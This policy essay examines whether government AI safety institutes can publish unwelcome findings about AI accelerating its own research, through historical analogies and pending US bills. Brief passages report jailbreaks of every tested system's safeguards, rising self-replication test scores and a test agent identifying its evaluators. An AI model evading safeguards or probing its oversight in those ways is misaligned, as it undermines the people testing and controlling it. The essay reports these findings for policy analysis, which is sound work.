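The figure about pay values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. It measures how much the researchers used the agents, not how much they got done. If OpenAI halved its prices, the figure would halve too, with no change in the research.

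The figure of six days is harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI had reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Either the researchers had nearly doubled their use of agents in a few months, or the two figures count different groups of staff. Neither figure measures how much faster research became. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had become about twice as fast.

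### A warning that some readers met as a declaration

The letter contains measurements, most of them made by others, but its conclusion is a warning rather than a declaration, because the directors wrote about what could happen and how unsure they were.

The directors came nearest to a declaration when they said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer", because they were describing a change that had already happened. But they didn't say how close it was now, how close it had been before, or what they would have to see to conclude that it had arrived, so there was no threshold against which anyone could check the claim.

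AISI had better material for a declaration than it used. METR had published its estimate for Anthropic 25 days earlier, and endorsing that estimate or explaining why AISI didn't trust it would have been more informative than another warning. Neither Inc. Russia nor The Straits Times reports that AISI did either. It is a little puzzling that METR put a large speed-up in the recent past while AISI's letter, as reported, described one as a possibility for 2027. AISI may have doubted METR's number, meant a bigger speed-up, or preferred not to endorse someone else's estimate on the government's behalf.

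Some journalists were less careful. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen's (2026) *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* says below its headline that a new breakthrough "has accelerated" AI development and that the people behind it risk losing control. Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* says Burnham's advisers predict that the technology is close to slipping out of human control. ITPro's headline describes AI soon operating "without human control", though the letter was about AI building other AI. The Lebanese site Lebanon24, however, explains that the British warnings didn't mean AI could already develop itself independently.

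Burnham's wording also got stronger. In his press statement, he said the world was "approaching" a dangerous tipping point. He told the MPs it was "at the tipping point", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which carries the Associated Press's report. But he also told them that it wasn't "all doom".

The Danish "has accelerated" may well be true. If METR is right, AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated, though because of steadily better research assistants rather than a single breakthrough. But AISI hadn't said so, and a Danish reader could easily think the British government had declared what only METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had estimated.

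A hedge protects an institute from criticism by people who read the letter, but most people will see only a headline. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, many of them will remember AISI as having raised a false alarm. Hedging is therefore less safe than it looks for the next director who has to word a warning, because her institute could suffer some of the damage of a mistaken declaration without making one.

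### From a Sunday letter to the G20

Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Saturday. AISI briefed him the same weekend, and the letter is dated Sunday. On Monday he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. His office published its statement at 15:14 and the letter ten minutes later. That evening he sent the MPs a letter of his own, which his office published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

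10 Downing Street says that the prime minister asked AISI to publish its letter. It doesn't say who, if anyone, asked AISI to write it, and nobody else seems to have established that. The directors may have written because they were worried, or because Burnham wanted their views in writing before he met the MPs.

The timing suggests that Burnham's office at least knew the letter was coming. Within about a day of its date, he had a new cabinet committee, a plan for the G20 and a named international agreement to announce. Officials are unlikely to have put all that together on a Sunday night. The statement mentions his conversations with AISI "over recent days", so the letter probably recorded advice he had already heard.

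The agreement he proposed, the Manchester Compact, has four parts, which he calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

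None of these would limit how much research AI may do, or how fast. But the second and third would help measure self-acceleration, because they would give outsiders some of the evidence that the companies now keep to themselves.

AISI's part is to write voluntary standards. According to Inc. Russia, it intends to publish drafts within weeks, covering monitoring of the most capable models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Downing Street wants the details published before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. At present each developer decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether it follows its own rules. If several developers reported their automation in the same way, AISI could at least compare them.

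Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he told the MPs that the world couldn't wait that long to act. The G20 works by consensus, so he will also need the agreement of Donald Trump, who has dismissed international guardrails.

Most MPs learned what AISI thought when the prime minister told them. Three months earlier, a parliamentary committee studying AI, business and the future of work had been trying to hear from the institute directly. It asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when the committee's members would be away. The committee complained in a letter on the UK Parliament website that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay may only reflect a busy summer with a change of directors, although AISI found time for the prime minister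 within a weekend.

### How others took it

On the Monday, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reports. (Polish Express describes this as a delay to the model's release, which would be a smaller concession.) Nobody has shown that the letter caused the delay. Amodei had spoken to Burnham by phone two days before, but companies don't usually change their training schedules because of one call.

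Amodei also published a second essay on pacing AI development, in which he argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. AISI's letter gives the objection some official support. If there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, it isn't clear how anybody could be confident that careful development would make the risk very small. Amodei could answer that better techniques will exist by the time such systems do, and AISI hadn't ruled that out.

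Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, thought Burnham had asked for too little. He told ITPro that developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily, and that Britain should make transparency a condition of doing business there. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, predicted on the BBC's Newsnight that there would be a very large number of hacking incidents in 2027. That fear is more immediate than the one in the letter, and it was easy to share that week because an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just forced some services offline. Burnham said AI had helped with the attack.

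The US government doesn't seem to have replied. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's aim of winning the race against China, but the only Trump statement it quoted was a post from September. CAISI would be the natural body to respond to AISI's reading of the evidence, but it doesn't appear to have publicly agreed or disagreed with it.

### What AISI had published before

One letter is a small sample. AISI's earlier record gives a better idea of how freely it speaks, especially since most of that record dates from before Burnham became prime minister in July 2026.

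In December 2025, while Keir Starmer was prime minister, AISI published the first public summary of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which contained several unwelcome results. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Models' success rates on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI had also found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, presumably including systems from companies that had signed agreements with ministers. The figures are in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

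AISI hedged in that case too. It wrote that models were unlikely to succeed in replicating themselves in the real world, partly because they struggled to get and keep new computers, and that there was no evidence yet of models trying to do so unprompted.

It came closest to research automation on software engineering. In 2023 models could finish about 5% of programming tasks that take a person an hour, and by the end of 2025 some could finish more than 40%.

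The government willingly publicised all this, and it framed the results in its own way. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that evidence would let Britain unlock AI's benefits "for growth, better public services and national renewal", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives building trust as one of the reasons for publishing. Two headlines about the same report show how well this framing worked. Transformer led with novices and dangerous lab work, while Computer Weekly ran *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

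Both headlines are accurate. AISI's testers had needed minutes to get past the safeguards of earlier models and several hours for later ones. But a growth mandate could shape what the public hears even when ministers leave every finding in, because a report that long contains some good news they can emphasise. Computer Weekly notes that AISI was careful not to offer policy recommendations, which made this easier.

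AISI also published things that CAISI didn't. In spring 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, named the model, and reported a "significant improvement" on simulated cyberattacks with several steps. In April, it described a slightly embarrassing experiment of its own on its blog. Staff had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out which organisation was running the test, guessed the identity of one of the people, and pieced together a timeline of some of their research.

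AISI had issued warnings before. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords quoted it in January 2026 as saying that a worst case could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had already warned of future systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library notes. In May 2026, Jade Leung, who still held both her jobs, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond.

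By October AISI was also publishing guidance on gaps in how people evaluate the most capable models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Much of the letter was therefore not new. The directors added research automation and a possible date, and they sent the letter to someone who could act on it.

### Did Burnham want to hear it?

The encouraging reading is that a growth mandate isn't enough to stop an institute from giving an unwelcome warning. AISI's formal mandate doesn't seem to have changed since February 2025, when Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, allowed for risks that come from the models themselves. In mid-2026, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* still opened with AI's place in the government's plan for economic growth, and gave building public trust and ensuring safe adoption as the reasons for dealing with the risks. The directors wrote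 the November letter even though it was unlikely to build trust in AI at the time.

AISI's mandate did grow after the letter. Burnham told the institute to prepare international standards and offered its expertise to other countries, which gave it more to do about the danger it had just described. Officials at AISI who worry about what happens to people who report bad news now have a fairly encouraging example.

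The less encouraging reading is that AISI gave this warning when it was useful to the prime minister. He had a hearing with MPs, had to explain a cyberattack and needed a theme for the UK's G20 presidency. The last budget had already put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and a dire letter from his own experts made that spending look farsighted.

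Burnham had apparently not wanted one for long. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for him or his team. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that in September, after the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to keep people safer. He had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table by then, so he wasn't ignoring the subject, but his statement fell well short of warning of a dangerous tipping point.

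Something changed the prime minister's mind between September and the end of November. It could have been METR's estimate, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, his talks with the developers, or AISI. The public record doesn't establish whether it was AISI. If AISI spent weeks privately persuading him to care about this despite his other priorities, then his welcoming the letter counts in the institute's favour. If something else changed his mind, AISI told him what he already believed.

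Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AISI would warn of a danger whatever the prime minister wanted, and a 50% chance that it would warn only if he welcomed the warning. If she is 90% sure that Burnham welcomed this one, the letter should raise her confidence that AISI would warn regardless only from 50% to 53%, because an institute that needed him to welcome the warning would almost certainly have sent the letter too. If she thinks there was only a 30% chance that he would welcome it, her confidence should rise to 77%. Both results assume that AISI had the same evidence either way. The preparations in Downing Street suggest that the 90% estimate is closer to the truth.

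The earlier publications are stronger evidence that an institute can speak, because there is less sign that anyone in government was waiting for them. Starmer's ministers could have delayed or buried the Trends Report, but they launched it. No one has pointed out a political purpose for AISI's post about OpenClaw. Still, none of these publications forced a minister to slow AI development or explain why not, and a declaration of self-acceleration would come much closer to doing that. There is no public case of AISI publishing something the prime minister had asked it to hold back.

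Burnham wanted a warning, but he also needed an institute that could produce one. AISI could write down its view at short notice because its staff had spent three years testing models and had persuaded two rival developers to share data. That access is fragile. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and a government spokesperson responded that the two continued to "collaborate closely". By November, AISI was again testing Anthropic's newest model before its release. If the White House had wanted a similar letter from CAISI, CAISI might not have had much to put in it.

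AISI may now find it harder to publish a reassuring finding than a warning. Burnham has told the G20 countries that the world is near a tipping point, and has named a compact after the city where he used to be mayor. Suppose AISI's testers find next summer that a chip shortage is holding research back and progress has slowed. That would be good news for almost everyone, but very awkward for a prime minister trying to get the compact signed by November.

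## What has protected unwelcome official findings elsewhere, and what is proposed here

An institute that can speak freely only when the prime minister agrees with it will have trouble with good news as well as bad. Governments have had this problem with nuclear reactors, beef and job figures. The United States has mostly avoided it with recessions because a private committee announces them. These four cases are useful for judging the CAISI bills that were before Congress in December 2026.

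### Two jobs at the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission two conflicting jobs. The commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and it also had to license the stations and make sure they were safe.

A 1957 study for the commission put the death toll of a very bad reactor accident at up to 3,400. In 1964 the commission asked for an update. Reactors were much bigger by then, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The commission didn't publish the update, and the papers came out only in 1973, under pressure from a freedom of information request. It had some reason to withhold them, because the calculation assumed that the safety systems failed almost completely, and officials feared that people would remember the number and forget the assumption. Anyone withholding an uncertain estimate of how much AI is speeding up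 its own development could give the same reason.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. The split was only partly effective. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. The law also allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Donald Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds.

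To follow the example of 1974, Congress would have to leave testing with CAISI and give the job of promoting American AI to somebody else. The case for this is weaker than it was for reactors, because CAISI can't license anything or stop a release, so its mixed duties can distort only what it says. Splitting the duties would also make CAISI's warnings somewhat less credible, since a warning is more believable when it comes from enthusiasts.

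### Reassurance about beef

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after farmers and shared responsibility for food safety. In late 1986 government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, BSE ("mad cow disease"). For most of the next ten years, ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told the House of Commons that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from BSE. Nearly 180 people in Britain have died of the human disease.

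The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 and mostly did not blame the ministry's divided loyalties. It concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Officials sincerely thought the risk was remote, and they reassured people because they feared a panic. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government later announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed and stopped believing what it told them about risk.

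The episode that matters most for an AI institute began in 1989, when a group of scientists under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised that the risk to people was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years, and the inquiry found that they lost sight of the warning. The scientists' report was public the whole time, so publication alone wasn't enough. Nobody had the job of repeating the warning each time a minister quoted only the reassurance.

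Britain's Food Standards Agency, set up in April 2000, is allowed to publish the advice it gives ministers. With a similar power, AISI could correct a minister who understated a finding or a newspaper that reported a hedged warning as a firm conclusion.

The comparison with BSE fails on how the truth came out. Doctors could examine the victims of BSE, and after March 1996 nobody could maintain the earlier reassurances. If AI research speeds up gradually and people keep arguing about how to measure it, there may never be an event that exposes a false reassurance so plainly.

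### The job figures of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its May and June figures by a combined 258,000. Trump claimed, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged, and dismissed the head of the bureau, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The law gave her a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so it did not protect her from dismissal.

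The next monthly report came out on schedule on 5 September and was worse, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and a loss of jobs in June. Four days later the bureau estimated that it had overcounted employment in the year to March by 911,000. The schedule held until 1 October, when the government shut down because Congress hadn't passed a spending law. The September report came out seven weeks late, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October because nobody had interviewed the households.

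The bureau announces its release dates long in advance, so an official who is afraid to publish bad news can't suppress it by simply never deciding to publish. She would have to withhold a scheduled release, and Wall Street banks would notice within a minute of the time it was due.

A publication schedule makes silence much more damaging for whoever orders it. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose CAISI had promised a quarterly estimate of the speed of AI research and then missed a date. Before the missed date, a listener thought there was a 30% chance that AI had passed some threshold. She also thinks officials would withhold the estimate half the time if AI had passed it, but only 5% of the time if it hadn't. She should now be 81% sure that it has. If one release in five also slips for unrelated reasons, such as a government shutdown, she should still be 52% sure. If no release had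 been scheduled, silence from an institute under pressure should leave her at about 26%.

The bureau has advantages that CAISI lacks. Its monthly survey covers about 120,000 employers and government bodies, and most of them answer voluntarily, so one company's refusal makes almost no difference. An index of AI research would depend on perhaps five developers, so one refusal could ruin it. The bureau also checks its survey against the tax records that nearly all employers must file. If a new commissioner inflated the job numbers, those records would eventually show it. CAISI would have no similar check on Anthropic, because only Anthropic has records of how fast its research is going.

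### Dating a recession

In the United States, a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit outside the government, decides when a recession began. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It publishes this definition and the main statistics it looks at, such as employment and household income.

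These criteria leave room for judgment. The slump of 2020 lasted only two months, but it was so deep and widespread that the committee called it a recession. According to the figures available at the time, output fell in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and many people define a recession as two consecutive quarters of decline. The committee did not announce a recession, and later revisions changed one of the two quarters to growth.

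The committee's caution makes it slow. Since 1980 it has taken between four and 21 months to announce a turning point. It dated the start of the great recession to December 2007 but announced this on 1 December 2008, after Lehman Brothers had collapsed and Congress had voted to rescue the banks. Economists can tolerate the delay because nobody needs the committee's permission to act. With AI the same delay would do more harm. If the length of hacking task that a model can finish doubles every five months, after a year models will be able to finish tasks more than five times as long.

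METR is the closest thing AI has to such a committee, and it is much faster. On 5 November it published its judgment on Anthropic's pace in October. But the recession committee works from statistics that the government publishes for everyone, while METR needed an invitation. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This right is modest but valuable, because readers at least know where information has been withheld.

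A patient committee might also have waited for the estimates to settle. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. A later card for a smaller model gave about 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 only when the newest internal models were included. The increase could reflect a real acceleration, or the estimate could simply change with each new data point.

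### The missing definition

Researchers don't broadly agree on what counts as AI research automation, and this is where all four comparisons are weakest. Statisticians can miscount jobs, but they broadly agree on what a job is. A calendar is useful only if people agree on which number to publish, and an outside committee needs some shared idea of what event it is dating.

Anthropic's threshold shows how little a criterion settles when whoever applies it has a stake in the answer. A few days before METR's report, the company told investors in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the passage. Soon afterwards, when it released Mythos 5.2, the company judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the filing didn't say the company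 had already met the definition. Companies also tend to list every conceivable risk for investors, because the law can punish them for leaving one out. Still, one of the company's most candid statements on the subject appeared in a document for investors.

Hyperdimensional's author, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, thinks the discussion has become unfocused. He wants laws to keep people in control of AI development but worries that fear of runaway AI will lead to policies against using AI to improve AI at all. He also mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's growing spending on chips explains its progress. METR had looked at training compute and disagreed with them. People who date recessions also have disputes, but they rarely have to argue about whether a recession is different from normal economic activity.

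An institute could still publish a working definition and let people object to it. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests something similar for policy. It proposes specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them through careful analysis. If AI exceeded a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to shift computing power and talent to spreading AI's benefits or making automated research safer.

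Agreeing on consequences beforehand would make a declaration more useful but also riskier to make. No tax or benefit changes automatically when the recession committee makes an announcement, which may be one reason politicians leave it alone. If a number from CAISI could redirect billions of dollars of computing power, everyone affected would have a reason to fight over how CAISI calculated it. It might be wiser to publish the measurement for a year or two before attaching consequences to it.

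### Writing CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, so a commerce secretary could not abolish it alone. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios of the White House agreed with writing CAISI into law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards.

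The text that Obernolte put before the U.S. Congress in June does little to protect CAISI's director from dismissal. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a suitably qualified director, with no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for removal. CAISI would stay in NIST. The secretary "may", but need not, study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency there.

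The bill would raise the limit on CAISI's budget, but Congress would still vote on the funding each year. It would also let the secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would make it easier to recruit people who can read a developer's training records.

The provisions on publication are the most interesting. CAISI would have to publish its standards and guidelines. For its evaluations of models, the heading is "Optional publication", and the director may release any of them "as the Director determines appropriate". This is better than it sounds. If the White House told her to hold back a report, as it reportedly did in June, she could point to a law that gives the decision to her. (She would need to be fairly brave, since the secretary could replace her the next day.)

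But another clause bars the director from publishing any information that a developer supplied, unless the developer consents. She could therefore report freely on a Chinese model that anyone can download, but would often need a company's permission to report on an American one. CAISI has roughly followed this pattern so far, and the bill would make it law. It isn't clear whether "about twice as fast" counts as the developer's information if CAISI worked it out from the developer's records. The bill also doesn't give her METR's right to tell readers that something important is missing.

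Every year, within 90 days of the president's budget, the secretary would have to report to two committees of Congress on several subjects, including new capabilities that could affect national or economic security. AI speeding up its own development would fit, particularly as members in committee tasked CAISI with tracking trends in autonomous AI research. The director would also have to compare American and foreign progress towards "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones". She would choose the milestones, so she could define one for research automation. But the report would come from the secretary, and he would send it to Congress instead of publishing it.

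The director could submit assessments directly to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office. This would stop the Commerce Department from filtering bad news before it reaches them, but it would not inform anyone outside the government.

### Taking CAISI out of NIST

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. The commerce secretary would set up CAISI directly rather than through NIST, leaving one fewer office between a finding and the public. But CAISI would lose its place in a scientific agency with a long tradition of routine measurement, which a secretary's political staff lack.

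Moving CAISI wouldn't separate its two jobs either. The draft lists both measuring national security risks and working to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI among its purposes. On paper, CAISI would still combine promotion and risk assessment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

The draft does more about funding than the other bill. CAISI could charge fees to the largest developers and to the private auditors it licensed, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. With enough fee income, it could probably have kept some staff at work through a shutdown like the one that disrupted the release schedule for the job figures. But it would depend partly on payments from the companies it judges. The fees would be compulsory and CAISI would set them by a public rule, so a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report, though it could still lobby Congress for lower fees.

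Developers of frontier models would have to hire one of the licensed auditors, and CAISI would have to publish periodic reports summarising the auditors' findings. But the reports would give aggregate findings, and the director would decide what to redact. The auditors would mainly assess "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, from weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, or a model that escapes control. A company whose research had doubled in speed, with nobody hurt, would fall outside that definition.

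Most of these arrangements would expire after three years, and the Cato Institute doubts that such an elaborate system makes sense if it expires that soon. The other bill would expire after five years. An expiry date also puts pressure on a director who wants her institute to survive, because she has to stay on good terms with whoever votes on renewing it.

### A duty to look

Neither text, as first written, names research automation, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is almost entirely about it. The Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced the bill in late August. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides' office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of pacing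 automated AI development.

The bill would require the head of NIST to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to carry out AI research on their own. Whitesides's office says CAISI would do this work, though the bill doesn't mention CAISI.

NIST also couldn't sign a new agreement to test a frontier model before release unless the testing covered the model's ability to do AI research and the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build the model. That disclosure could include any figure the company already kept, an estimate of how much AI had done without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

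A company that counts its agents' working days, as OpenAI does, would have to give NIST the count if NIST asked. If several developers answered, NIST could start to compare their figures and would know the methods behind them. An official who wanted to study self-acceleration would no longer have to argue that the subject was part of her job.

She would still have no duty to tell anyone NIST's results, because the bill doesn't require a report to the public or to Congress. It also sets no threshold, does nothing about dismissal, and provides no money for the extra work.

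The conditions apply only when a developer wants a test before release. According to MeriTalk, Harrigan's office stressed that taking part would remain voluntary. A developer that disliked the questions could refuse to sign, and NIST would then lose the hacking and weapons tests as well. Models that a company uses internally and never submits for testing would not be covered.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

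None of the three had become law. The AI Security and Innovation Act had got no further than its committee vote in June, the last step that AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists. Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. There was no sign of that vote by the start of the month. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists that bill as introduced. In February, four senators introduced a bill to codify CAISI. MeriTalk notes that an earlier version got through committee in 2024 but didn't become law either.

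Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again in a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan, perhaps without Obernolte, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's safety rules for developers. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

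That would give access to the evidence, which the other bills largely leave developers to share voluntarily. But the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the tests compulsory and give them to the National Security Agency. Developers would have to hand over models and information about their training before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. It could end up with the best evidence in Washington on how AI is building AI, but it is among the agencies least likely to announce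 such a finding publicly.

| Proposal | Dismissal | Money | Publication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Director still removable at will | Higher ceiling, same yearly vote | Director may publish; developers can block their own information | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director still removable at will | Fees that CAISI can spend without a vote | Aggregate audit reports required | Compulsory audits, though on catastrophic risk |
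| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No change | No change | No duty to publish | Developers must answer, but only if they sign up for testing |
| American AI Security Act | No change for CAISI | No change for CAISI | The security agency holds the results | Compulsory before release |

Others would rather take the judgment away from the existing agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on the companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, consider his idea another piecemeal fix and want a new expert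 agency with power to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. A clearinghouse could make an unwelcome announcement without asking a minister, as the recession committee can, but unlike the committee it would need a law or the developers' permission before it had anything to announce.

### A statute for AISI

In November 2024, Peter Kyle said that a planned AI bill would make Britain's AISI an arm's-length body. No such bill seems to have reached Parliament by December 2026. Andy Burnham's plans of 30 November gave AISI more work but did not change its legal status.

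If ministers take the idea up again, the Food Standards Act 1999 would be a reasonable model. It lets the food agency publish its advice to ministers, and most other information it holds, once it has weighed the public interest against confidentiality. With a similar power, AISI could have published its November letter without a request from the prime minister. Ministers would presumably still appoint its leaders and decide its budget, so two of the three pressures would remain, although a budget cut soon after a publication would be easy to see.

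The food agency can also send people into a business to collect information. That would be harder for AISI because Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament would probably have to make access to the American companies' records a condition of selling AI in Britain, and then decide what to do if one of them chose to leave the British market.
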